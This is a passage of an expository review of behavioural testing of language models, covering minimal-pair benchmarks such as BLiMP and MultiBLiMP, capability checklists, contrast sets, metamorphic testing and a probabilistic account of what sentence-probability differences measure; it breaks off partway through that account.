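# Behavioural testing of language models with minimal pairs and capability checklists

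## Testing a language model by its inputs and outputs

Behavioural testing looks for a language model's failures by giving it chosen inputs and checking its outputs, without examining the computation in between. Suppose a model classifies hotel reviews as positive or negative, and it labels "The room was not bad" as negative. The tester has found one mistake and has some reason to suspect that the model handles negation poorly. The best-known tests of this kind date from around 2020, when models were much smaller. Researchers still use the designs, but many of the original results are out of date.

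### What a language model returns

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, define a language model in the standard way, as a system that computes a probability distribution over possible next words. The units are actually tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given the text "The moon", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. A separate procedure then picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The procedure could always pick the most probable token, but most systems choose partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

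The same numbers also yield a probability for a whole sentence, including a sentence that somebody else wrote. The tester feeds the sentence in and reads off, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Multiplying these gives the probability of the sentence. Since the product of many small numbers is tiny, it is easier to take logarithms and add:

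log P(sentence) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + log P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) + …

This sum is the sentence's log-probability. In an invented example, "The" has probability 0.05 at the start of a text, "moon" has probability 0.001 after "The", and "emerges" has probability 0.002 after "The moon". The natural logarithms are about −3.0, −6.9 and −6.2, so the log-probability of "The moon emerges" is about −16.1. If "emerge" has probability 0.0001 in the last position, the log-probability of "The moon emerge" is about −19.1. The gap of 3.0 means that the model assigns the grammatical version about twenty times the probability of the ungrammatical one. Some papers instead report surprisal, which is the log-probability with its sign reversed, so an improbable sentence has a high value.

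A sentence's log-probability means little by itself, because long sentences and sentences with rare words get low values even when they are well formed. Testers therefore nearly always compare two sentences within one model. Comparing across models takes more care, because models split text into tokens differently. *LLMbench* (2026), which describes a tool for reading model outputs side by side, gives the example of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose tokens are not the same units.

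### Three levels of access

How much of this a tester can see depends on who runs the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access that companies give to outside evaluators into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels. The grey-box level includes log-probabilities, which are the part that matters for behavioural testing, along with some fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own data) and a partial view of internal activity.

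| Access | What the tester sees | Tests it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (black-box) | The written answer | Any test that scores the answer itself; repeated questions, to estimate how often an answer comes up |
| Text with probabilities (part of grey-box) | The answer, plus log-probabilities for some or all tokens | The same, plus comparisons of sentence probability where the interface will score a sentence that the tester supplies |
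| Weights and activations (white-box) | The model's learned numbers and its internal activity on each input | All of these, plus experiments that read or change the internal activity |

A test that uses log-probabilities is still behavioural, because the model outputs these values for a given input and the tester can read them without knowing how the model computed them.

The condition in the middle row matters because some commercial interfaces return log-probabilities only for tokens that the model has just generated, as *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports. These are little help in comparing two sentences that the model did not write. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the same paper instead tries asking a yes-or-no question and subtracting the log-probability of "no" from that of "yes" for the first token of the answer. It describes this as a weaker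 check, not equivalent to scoring the supplied text. Another option is to sample many answers and count how often each occurs, but *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) points out that this is less efficient than reading the probability in a single pass.

Michaelov and colleagues point out that the probability a model states when asked is not guaranteed to match the one in its output distribution. Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical has a related problem. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) imagine a model whose training data never included the word "grammatical". It could have learned as much about sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to answer. Stated figures may work quite well for other purposes. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence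 for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) had models grade summaries and found that, on recent GPT models, carefully prompted statements of confidence performed better on subjective criteria than scores computed from log-probabilities. This result is about grading and does not show that stated confidence measures a sentence's probability.

Access to the probabilities has been shrinking. According to Hsiao, Anthropic's Claude models never returned them, Google's Gemini returned them at version 2.5 Pro but stopped at 3.1 Pro, and only OpenAI's GPT family still provides them across several releases. Tests that compare sentence probabilities are therefore mostly run on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

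Testers with text-only access also can't be sure exactly what they are testing. A commercial product may combine the model with a hidden system prompt (instructions that the provider places before the user's text), filters, web search or a calculator, so a success or failure may come from these additions rather than the model. The product can also change without notice. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test that asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether a number is prime, in which performance shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. They conclude that closed models can be used to show that a behaviour is possible, but that evaluating or comparing them is reliable "only in principle" until providers let researchers fix the version and separate the model from the additions.

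### Why accuracy on held-out data hides failures

The usual way to measure a model is to collect many examples with known answers, train on most of them, and report the share of correct answers on the rest, called held-out data. This identifies models that have only memorised their training examples. Researchers developed behavioural tests because this method misses other faults.

One problem is that the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples and have the same gaps. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, give an example from SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Earlier researchers had noticed that the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" are common in contradictions but almost never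 occur in pairs where the second sentence follows, in either the training or the test data. A model can therefore use the rule "if there is a cat, the second sentence does not follow" and be right nearly every time.

Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning a simple rule that gives right answers on common examples without the intended capability. A tester can expose this one with a single pair, "A cat is asleep on a chair" and "A cat is on a chair". The second sentence follows from the first, but the rule gives the wrong answer. The held-out data contain hardly any pairs like that, so the fault barely lowers the accuracy figure.

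The other problem is that accuracy is a single average. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) argue that this makes it hard to see where a model fails and how to repair it. Suppose a test has 1,000 hotel reviews, 30 of which depend on a negation. A model would score 97% if it got only those 30 wrong, and also if it made 30 errors at random, some of them perhaps due to bad labels. In the first case, the model has a definite fault that a developer could work on, but the score doesn't show it.

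Gardner and colleagues were writing about models trained on one part of a dataset and tested on another. General-purpose models now learn mostly from text gathered across the web, so the argument about shared gaps applies to them less directly, but their training text may include the test itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, cite evidence that even one copy of a benchmark in the training text can inflate the score. They add that models often reach the maximum score on a benchmark well before they have the broader ability it was meant to measure, and after that the benchmark can't be used to find their remaining failures.

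### Origins in linguistics and software testing

Linguists isolated one difference at a time long before language models existed. The English words "pat" and "bat" differ in a single sound and mean different things, so English must treat *p* and *b* as separate sounds. Two such words are called a minimal pair. Mid-twentieth-century linguists used minimal pairs to work out the sound systems of languages they did not yet know. The result holds only for the variety of the language tested. In some North American accents, for example, "bag" and "beg" sound nearly alike, so the pair is not evidence of separate vowels in those accents. Applied to sentences, the method gives pairs such as "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge", which differ only in the verb ending.

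Behavioural testing of language models also draws on black-box testing from software engineering, in which an engineer checks a program against what it is supposed to do, without looking at its code. The engineer needs a way to tell whether an output is right, called a test oracle, and often none is available. For example, it is hard to confirm by hand that a route through a large network is the shortest one.

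*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to find bugs in a program without knowing the correct output. Suppose a program returns *p* as the shortest distance from *x* to *y* in a network where every link runs both ways. It should also return *p* for the distance from *y* to *x*. For any point on the reported route, the distances it returns from *x* to that point and from that point to *y* should add up to *p*. If either check fails, the program has a bug. Passing proves much less, because a program that returned zero for every distance would pass both checks.

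The general method is to change an input in a known way and state how the output should respond. For language, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the relation that replacing a word with a synonym of the same sentiment should not change the predicted sentiment. Such a relation needs no labelled answers, so a tester can apply it to as many sentences as computing time allows. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) reports on a study that used 36 relations to run about 560,000 such tests on the now outdated models GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, 18% of the tests failed.

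Language is less exact than network distances, however, and a paraphrase can unintentionally change the meaning. When Terragni's group checked 937 of the apparent failures by hand, only about 62% were genuine. If that sample is typical, about one test in nine revealed a real fault, so the tests still found many faults.

### Three designs

Three designs dominate behavioural testing of language models. Minimal pairs of sentences come directly from the linguists' method. The tester checks whether the model gives "The moon emerges" a higher probability than "The moon emerge", usually over thousands of pairs, as in BLiMP, a 2020 collection for English. A capability checklist starts from a list of skills that a task needs, such as handling negation, and supplies many simple cases for each. For instance, Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList generates sentences like "I didn't love the food", which a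 model should label as negative. Two of its three types of test come from metamorphic testing. A contrast set starts from an example in an existing test set, which an expert edits slightly so that the right answer usually changes. In one case from Gardner and colleagues, the model has to say whether a remark about school uniforms and social divisions supports or opposes a claim. The expert edits the claim so that uniforms are "banned" rather than "worn", which changes the right answer from "against" to "for".

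### Three questions

People draw conclusions of quite different strength from tests like these, and it helps to keep three questions apart: does the model fail, on which inputs does it fail, and what mechanism makes it fail? (The mechanism is the internal computation that produces a given output.)

One clear mistake shows that a model fails, but no number of correct answers can show that it doesn't. Gardner and colleagues say their contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning that the sets can show that a model departs from the correct behaviour near some example but cannot confirm that it never does.

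To find out which inputs cause the failure, a tester needs a planned set of cases. If the hotel-review model gets "The room was not bad" wrong, it may fail on every negation, only on negated criticism, or only when "not" is far from the word it modifies. Knowing which of these is true helps a developer, even without an explanation of why the model fails.

The mechanism is the hardest of the three to identify. In ordinary software, as Terragni observes, a failing test leads to a place in the code, whereas the cause of a language model's error may lie among billions of learned numbers. In the hotel reviews, a model that ignores "not" and a model that treats "not" itself as an unpleasant word will both call "The room was not bad" negative. Testing "The room was not good" helps distinguish them, because the first model should call it positive and the second may well not. More inputs can rule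 out more explanations in this way. But Barez and colleagues warn that two models with identical inputs and outputs can still carry out radically different computations, and no further choice of inputs would distinguish them.

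## How minimal pairs of sentences are built and checked

### The first agreement tests

English present-tense verbs agree with their subjects, which may be several words away. In "The keys to the cabinet are here", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor, because people sometimes make the verb agree with it by mistake.

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg turned this into a test of language models in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016). An LSTM is a neural network that reads text one word at a time, a design common before the transformer replaced it. The researchers took sentences from Wikipedia and switched the verb between singular and plural to give each one an ungrammatical partner. A model passed if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one after the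 same opening words. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) recount in *MultiBLiMP 1.0* that the models of the time struggled when the subject was far from the verb or an attractor came between them.

Switching verbs in real text works for agreement but for little else. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018), Marvin and Linzen instead wrote small grammars that generate sentences, so they could make the agreement problems harder. They added pairs for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and for words such as "ever", which normally need a negative or a question. They compared the probabilities of whole sentences. The grammars' vocabulary had fewer than 200 items.

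Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019; journal version 2020) extended the method to much more of English grammar in *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. It has 67 sets, called paradigms, of 1,000 pairs each. Each paradigm isolates one contrast, and the paradigms fall into 12 broader phenomena.

### How BLiMP makes a pair

One paradigm contains pairs like "The sisters who met Cheryl bake" and "The sisters who met Cheryl bakes". A linguist writes a template that lists the phrases in order: a subject, a relative clause with a noun of the opposite number, and a verb. A script then fills the slots from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. Each item has labels for its grammar and meaning, such as whether a noun is plural or a verb takes an object, which keep the script from combining words that don't fit together. The script writes two versions of the sentence, which here differ only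 in the ending of the last verb.

In BLiMP, the two sentences in a pair must have equal length, because longer sentences get lower log-probabilities, and they may differ in at most one vocabulary item. Warstadt and colleagues measure length in vocabulary entries, so the number of words can still differ. For example, "visit" and "drop by" each count as one entry. They report that these differences generally fall at random on both sides. The length rule also excludes all but a few special cases of ellipsis, in which a speaker leaves words out, because ellipsis usually makes a sentence shorter.

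Some grammatical rules are tested with more than one paradigm. One paradigm pairs "Rachelle had bought that chair" with "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and another pairs it with "Rachelle had bought those chair". A model that merely favoured singular nouns would do well on the first paradigm, but that preference would not help it on the second.

Warstadt and colleagues then recruited native speakers in the United States through a crowd-work site and collected 20 judgments on each of five pairs per paradigm. Judges chose the more acceptable sentence in each pair. The majority agreed with the intended label on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual judges agreed 88.6% of the time. The researchers kept a paradigm only if the majority agreed with the label on at least four of its five pairs, which excluded two paradigms. This check covered about one pair in 200. The labels on the other pairs are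 correct only if the template and the vocabulary labels are correct.

A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher log-probability, by however small a margin, and guessing would give 50% accuracy. This scoring rests on the assumption that, when length and wording are nearly equal, the remaining difference in probability reflects grammar. But whole-sentence probabilities also reflect some irrelevant information. In "The cats are numerous", the word "numerous" is much more likely after "are" than after "is", so a model could get the pair right without giving "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The cats". Warstadt and colleagues also tried comparing only the probability of the critical word, as Linzen's group had, and found similar results overall, with differences on some paradigms.

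### Early scores, and what word counts can solve

The first results are now dated. The strongest model tested was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (learned numbers), and the weakest was a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four using counts of word sequences in a large body of text.

| Phenomenon | Acceptable / unacceptable | 5-gram | GPT-2 | Individual people |
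|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 47.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark | 71.9 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself | 64.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Control and raising | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping | 68.5 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
| Determiner–noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs | 70.0 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
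| Ellipsis | … one important book and Stacey cleans a few / … one book and Stacey cleans a few important | 36.9 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| Filler–gap | Brett knew what / that many waiters find | 60.2 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle | 79.5 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing / Which is John fixing bikes | 57.2 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| Negative polarity | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 45.5 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
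| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 53.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 60.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| All (%) | | 61.2 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

The 5-gram score estimates how accurate a model can be using only local word statistics. If the 5-gram model got some pairs right from these statistics and chose at random on the rest, 61.2% would mean that the statistics were enough for about 22% of the pairs. That is only a rough guide, because the model scored far below chance on ellipsis, so the local sequences there must often make the wrong sentence more probable. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that local statistics probably can't solve the benchmark as a whole. They do work well on irregular forms, presumably because "Aaron broken the" is a very unusual string.

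The 5-gram model fails when the relevant words are further apart. When an adjective came between determiner and noun, as in "that nice man", its score fell by 35 points on average, while the neural models' scores fell by 3 to 5. Distance also affected GPT-2, which scored 22 points lower on subject–verb agreement when there was an attractor.

Rules about word order, including non-local ones, can also do well without any grammar. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) re-examined the benchmark. In four of the six subject–verb paradigms, the verb comes directly after its subject. The other two have an attractor, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence, so "agree with the first noun" solves them. The reflexive agreement pairs contain only one noun that the pronoun could refer to. The group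 wrote a simple rule of this kind for each of the 67 paradigms. The rules averaged 84.35%, higher than GPT-2's score, and fourteen of them were right every time.

This is strong evidence that the templates lack variety, but much weaker evidence about what models do. The researchers could look at each paradigm before writing its rule, while a language model gets the sentences with no hint of which contrast is being tested. The researchers don't claim that models use such rules, only that a high score can't rule them out. They recommend an existing set of sentences that linguists wrote by hand for a journal and a textbook. The set has 519 sentence types, with eight examples of each. The small models of the time fell further below people on pairs from that set than on BLiMP.

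### Scores in 2026

Sentence-probability scores have barely risen since GPT-2, which was trained on an estimated 8 billion tokens. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) gives a score of 84.16% for Llama-3 70B, which was trained on more than 15 trillion. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) reports scores between 78.4% and 81.9% for seven open-weight models, including two from the Gemma 4 family. More text and more parameters evidently do little to raise these scores. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that GPT-BERT reached 86% after training on only 100 million words. GPT-BERT learns partly by filling in blanked-out words, with the text on both sides visible.

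How close models come to human performance depends on the human baseline. Most papers use 88.6%, the average accuracy of individual judges, which is lowered by their careless mistakes. Bazin and colleagues suggest that the accuracy of the judges' majority vote, about 96%, may be a fairer baseline, and even GPT-BERT scores ten points below it.

The leading commercial models have no comparable score because testers can't get sentence probabilities from them. They do very well when shown both sentences and asked to choose. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) gave 348 BLiMP pairs to Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna. The majority vote of the three disagreed with the benchmark's label on only 1.7% of the pairs. So the plateau in the low eighties describes open models under one scoring rule, and current systems can tell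 most of these sentences apart. The scoring rule matters a great deal for models further trained to follow instructions. White and Arase found that the instruction-following version of Gemma 4 31B scored 58.9% on their new BLiMP-style pairs by sentence probability, and 88.3% when they asked it whether each sentence was acceptable.

Accuracy also varies widely between paradigms, which the average does not show. Llama-3 70B is at chance on two of them. One tests what a reflexive can refer to when it moves to the front, as in "It is herself that Karen criticised" against "It is herself that criticised Karen". The other tests questions that move a word out of a clause serving as the subject. On the original BLiMP sentences, White and Arase's models still lose a median of 22.3 points when a relative clause with an attractor separates subject and verb, about as much as GPT-2 lost in 2019.

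Accuracy is particularly lopsided on the pairs with "what" and "that". "Brett knew what many waiters find" is acceptable because "what" supplies the missing object of "find". If the object is present, "that" is correct. On White and Arase's new pairs with common words, the seven models average 96% when "that" is correct and 25% when "what" is. A model that favoured "that" regardless of what followed would produce this result. Warstadt and colleagues saw the same split in 2019 and warned against concluding from one paradigm that a model has learned a grammatical concept.

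Renduchintala and Bhatia tested whether the hard constructions are hard because they are too rare in ordinary text. They trained a small GPT-2 model on 100 million tokens and picked the nine paradigms on which it did worst. For each one they trained a new model from scratch, replacing 1% of the text with generated passages containing about 3,000 sentences of the relevant type. Eight of the nine scores rose. Accuracy on fronted reflexives went from 37.2% to 78.9%, well above Llama-3 70B's score, and about 30 example sentences were enough to reach 72.3%. A control model given the same amount of unrelated generated text did not show these gains.

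Rarity therefore looks like a large part of the explanation, at least for small models. But the added sentences followed the same syntactic template as the test, so the model may have learned the template without learning the wider rule. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 46.0% on one paradigm, which tests whether a reflexive agrees with the subject when another noun is closer.

### Other languages and other kinds of knowledge

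Researchers have since made minimal pairs for many languages. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian collection, distinguishes several ways of obtaining them. Some groups translate BLiMP's vocabulary and adapt its templates, and others collect examples from linguistics papers. RuBLiMP takes real sentences from large text collections, alters them by rule, and tries to avoid sentences that models may have seen in training.

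MultiBLiMP, by Jumelet and colleagues, covers the most languages (101) and has more than 128,000 pairs. A program made all the pairs from treebanks, which are collections of sentences with the grammatical role of each word marked. The program finds a subject and its verb, looks up the verb's other forms, and replaces the verb with a form that has the wrong number, person or gender.

A mismatch in number between subject and verb isn't an error in every language. In Turkish, a plural subject can take a plural or a singular verb, and the singular is more common. A model that gave the singular version a higher probability would be right about Turkish but marked wrong. The program therefore counts how often subjects and verbs match in real text. When the subject comes first, plural subjects have plural verbs 98.9% of the time in Dutch but only 16.1% of the time in Turkish. These counts help filter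 out pairs whose "wrong" sentence is actually fine. The group also made spot checks, but native speakers did not systematically validate the pairs.

Across 42 models, scores depended strongly on model size and the amount of training text in the language. Agreement is easy for models when that text is plentiful. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) cites an average of 95.8% on the European languages for models with only 125 million parameters.

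MultiBLiMP tests only agreement, so its scores overstate how well models handle grammar. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests polarity items, words such as "ever". In Icelandic, six models average 86.4% on MultiBLiMP's agreement pairs and 66.7% on the polarity pairs, of which there are only 47. Scores drop similarly in Romanian. EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, scored 96% on MultiBLiMP's Romanian pairs and 82% on *BLiMP-RO*, which Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) built around 50 phenomena. Several of these have no English counterpart. For instance, Romanian marks some direct objects with the word "pe", and "nobody came" is literally "nobody not has come". At least 50 native speakers judged each hand-written pair, and they chose the intended sentence 96% of the time.

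Some phenomena are too hard for every model researchers have tried. In *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a collection of Quebec French minimal pairs, one example is the preposition left without its noun. Qwen2.5 72B got 60.3% of those pairs right, compared with 55.6% for guessing, and people scored more than 20 points higher than the best models.

Minimal pairs can also test meaning. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) does this for nine English constructions, patterns that carry a meaning of their own. After "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma", a model should rate the statement that helping Emma is harder than helping Lisa as more probable than the reverse. The set also swaps the two names to expose a model that always picks the same person or the nearest noun.

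Language models learn grammar and meaning at different rates. In OLMo 2, an open model with saved copies from throughout its training, accuracy on BLiMP, which tests grammar, reached about 80% after 50 billion tokens and then rose by only a point or two. Accuracy on CxMP, which tests the meaning of constructions, kept rising until the end of training. Open models with 70 billion parameters still struggle with some of the constructions. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since superseded, interpreted most of them correctly, but a version of GPT-5 also generated the example sentences, which may have helped it. When Oba and Sugawara replaced the content words with invented ones, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy dropped to slightly above chance.

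### Common words and odd sentences

BLiMP's sentences are generated from a fixed vocabulary of mostly common words. White and Arase regenerated all 67 paradigms with words of controlled frequency, including nouns, verbs and adjectives that typically occur less than once in ten million words. Sentences with rarer words were much less probable, but the probabilities of both sentences in a pair fell together, and accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower with the rarest words than with the most common ones.

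The losses were concentrated in pairs that depend on knowing a particular word. Recognising that "Splicers weren't readjusted" is fine and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not requires knowing that "flounce" takes no object. Accuracy dropped by about 14 points on one passive paradigm but held steady on determiner–noun agreement, where the endings alone give the answer. Three native speakers who judged a sample also struggled. In the paradigms where models declined, they could not decide on about a third of the rarest pairs, often because they didn't know the words. Restricting the test to pairs that at least two of them supported reduced the models' decline with yes-or-no questions from 6.7 to 4.2 points, so a real weakness remains.

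Generated sentences can also be strange, like BLiMP's "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this does no harm because both sentences in a pair are equally implausible. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that implausibility may interact with the grammatical contrast, and they cite evidence that it affects people's judgments even when they choose between two sentences. Other errors are mechanical. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports six pairs in the released BLiMP data whose two sentences are identical. No model can get these pairs right, because identical sentences receive the same probability.

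### Doubtful labels, and models as judges

A more serious problem is a pair whose label native speakers don't accept. Checking every pair with people is slow and expensive, so Tang and Qu tested whether a language model could do it. They used the two public collections they found that release every human choice. One has 348 BLiMP pairs with about 20 judgments each, and the other has 1,693 Quebec French pairs with 12 each. They counted a label as rejected if no more than half of the judges chose the intended sentence, which was true of 19 BLiMP pairs (5.5%) and 112 French ones (6.6%). For example, the judges split evenly between "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", a BLiMP pair. A rejected label is not always a mistake, because the judges may speak different dialects or find both versions acceptable.

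For every pair, the three commercial models chose the better sentence and also rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5. Tang and Qu compared the models with panels of one, three and five people, and scored both against the judges who weren't on the panels.

On BLiMP, the models that chose between sentences agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, compared with 93.4% for a panel of five people. But they found only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose label people reject, while a single human judge found 47%. Agreement can be high even when a model misses most of the bad labels, because nearly all the labels are good. A judge who approved every label without reading the sentences would agree with the majority about 94.5% of the time and find no errors.

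Rating the sentences separately raised detection to between 38% and 52% but also produced many false alarms. Across both collections, these raters flagged 5.4% to 23.2% of the pairs that at least three quarters of people supported. On a measure that combines detection with false alarms, the best model matched one human judge but did worse than three. BLiMP has only 19 rejected pairs, so the comparison with three judges is statistically uncertain, and Tang and Qu call their result a weak pass of the criterion they set in advance.

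Their second finding is better supported. They scored ten open models, of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on the same pairs, then looked only at pairs whose labels people supported. Among these, across English and French combined, the pairs that their main filter (Gemini's ratings) had flagged were 18.9 points harder for the open models than the pairs it had accepted. For BLiMP alone the gap was 15.7 points, with a wide margin of error because it is based on 23 flagged pairs. The flagged pairs were harder for every combination of open model and judging method.

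In one French pair, 11 of 12 people chose a sentence with the word "copinages" over the same sentence with "plugs". Six of the seven model-based judging methods flagged the label as wrong, and eight of the ten open models gave the "plugs" version the higher probability. Deleting such pairs from a benchmark removes valid questions that models get wrong. Removing everything the main filter flagged raised the open models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing the same number of pairs at random. This distorts the models' absolute scores, but their ranking hardly changed.

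Some of this would happen with any judge, because pairs that confuse people tend to be hard for models as well. Pairs flagged by one person were 13.7 points harder, and those flagged by a panel of three were 21.7 points harder. Pairs flagged using Gemini's ratings fell between the two. The models that chose between sentences give stronger evidence of a shared bias, because they flagged about as many pairs as the panel did, but those pairs were 27 to 32 points harder. A repeat on Dutch pairs, with the whole procedure fixed beforehand, found a gap of 13.4 points for the main filter. Tang and Qu suggest that the judging models and the tested models have learned from similar text and so treat the same sentences as odd, but they did not test this. They advise sending flagged pairs to human judges rather than deleting them unchecked.

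Language models now write many of the pairs too. For BLiMP-RO, Popa and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write 6,000 more pairs for the same 50 phenomena, and human checkers discarded only 58. EuroLLM-9B scored 91% on the generated pairs and 82% on the hand-written ones, and the three other pretrained models also did better on the generated pairs. But small models that the group trained from scratch on ten million words of video captions did slightly worse on the generated pairs.

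## What a difference in probability between two sentences measures

A minimal-pair test counts the more probable sentence as the model's choice of the grammatical one. Linguists have long objected that probability and grammaticality are different. Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", was very improbable when he wrote it, yet speakers recognise it as grammatical and reject the same words in reverse order. Hu and colleagues accept the distinction and work out when a difference in probability is still evidence about grammar.

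### Messages and errors

Their theory starts from how text comes about. A writer has a message *m* in mind and puts it into words, either following the rules of the language (*g* = 1) or making an error (*g* = 0). The same string could come from several messages, with or without an error, so its probability adds up all the ways of producing it:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m), summed over all messages m and both values of g

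Here P(m) is the probability that somebody wants to express the message m. P(g | m) is the probability that they do so with an error or without one, depending on the value of g, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that they then produce the string s. The theory applies to any model that has learned roughly the right probabilities for strings, even if the model doesn't represent messages and errors separately.

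Hu and colleagues simplify the sum by assuming that each message has exactly one grammatical wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as two messages. Let *e* be the probability of an error, and let *K* be the number of different errors a writer could make at that step.

Nearly all the probability of a grammatical sentence *s* comes from people who meant *m* and made no error:

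P(s) ≈ (1 − e) · P(m)

Its ungrammatical partner *s′* can only come from an error. The likeliest source is somebody who meant *m* and made the one error that turns *s* into *s′*. An error occurs with probability *e*, and it is this particular error about one time in *K*:

P(s′) ≈ (e / K) · P(m)

Routes with two errors bring in a factor of (e / K)², which is small enough to ignore. Dividing the first line by the second, P(m) cancels:

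P(s) / P(s′) ≈ (1 − e) · K / e ≈ K / e

The ratio therefore depends on how rare errors are, not on how often people have reason to express the message. With illustrative values of *e* = 0.01 and *K* = 10, the grammatical sentence is about 1,000 times as probable as the other, a gap of 6.9 in log-probability. A better model should have a lower *e* and so a wider gap, while *K* depends mainly on the sentences.

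The derivation also requires errors to be about equally rare for all messages, which is not always true. Hu and colleagues mention sentences with clauses nested three deep, where errors are probably more common. The ungrammatical string must also not be one error away from other, much more common sentences, because those would add to its probability too.

### When the messages differ

If *s′* looks more like a slip in expressing some other message *m′*, the message probabilities no longer cancel:

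P(s) / P(s′) ≈ [P(m) / P(m′)] · K / e

With the same values, the ungrammatical sentence is more probable once *m′* is more than 1,000 times as likely as *m*. Hu and colleagues give the pair "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". Sentences about "he" are far more common than sentences about anyone called Cordelia. If they were 5,000 times as common, the ungrammatical sentence would be five times as probable, and a model would fail the test even if it handled reflexives perfectly.

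GPT-2 shows a reversal of this kind. Hu and colleagues combine "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges" into eight strings, of which three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

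Hu and colleagues count those two strings, which differ in a single word, among the seven minimal pairs in their example. But "The moon emerge" is equally close to "The moon emerges", whose message is much more likely, so the pair does not really hold the message constant. A one-word difference is therefore not enough to make a pair fair. Changing the verb instead of the noun, as in "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge", avoids the problem.

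It is also hard to guess which messages a model treats as probable. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found that models can give "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" a higher probability than the same sentence ending in "explorer", even though an explorer could conceivably issue a ticket. Under some conditions, every model they tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, did worse than chance at ranking unlikely events above impossible ones. The link between "brake" and "car" apparently affected the probabilities more than whether the event could happen. A tester therefore can't rely on common sense to check that two messages are equally probable for a model.

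### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Mandarin Chinese, taken from existing collections such as BLiMP. They scored the English sentences with GPT-2 and Llama-3 70B, and the Mandarin ones with two smaller models trained on Chinese.

The first prediction was that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would rise and fall together, because both depend on the same message, and that this correlation would weaken when the sentences were less alike in meaning. Similarity in meaning was measured with a separate model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. Both parts of the prediction held in both languages. This is fairly weak support, because two sentences that share nearly all their words would have similar probabilities on almost any account. The correlation does rule out the idea that a model gives all ungrammatical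 strings the same tiny probability.

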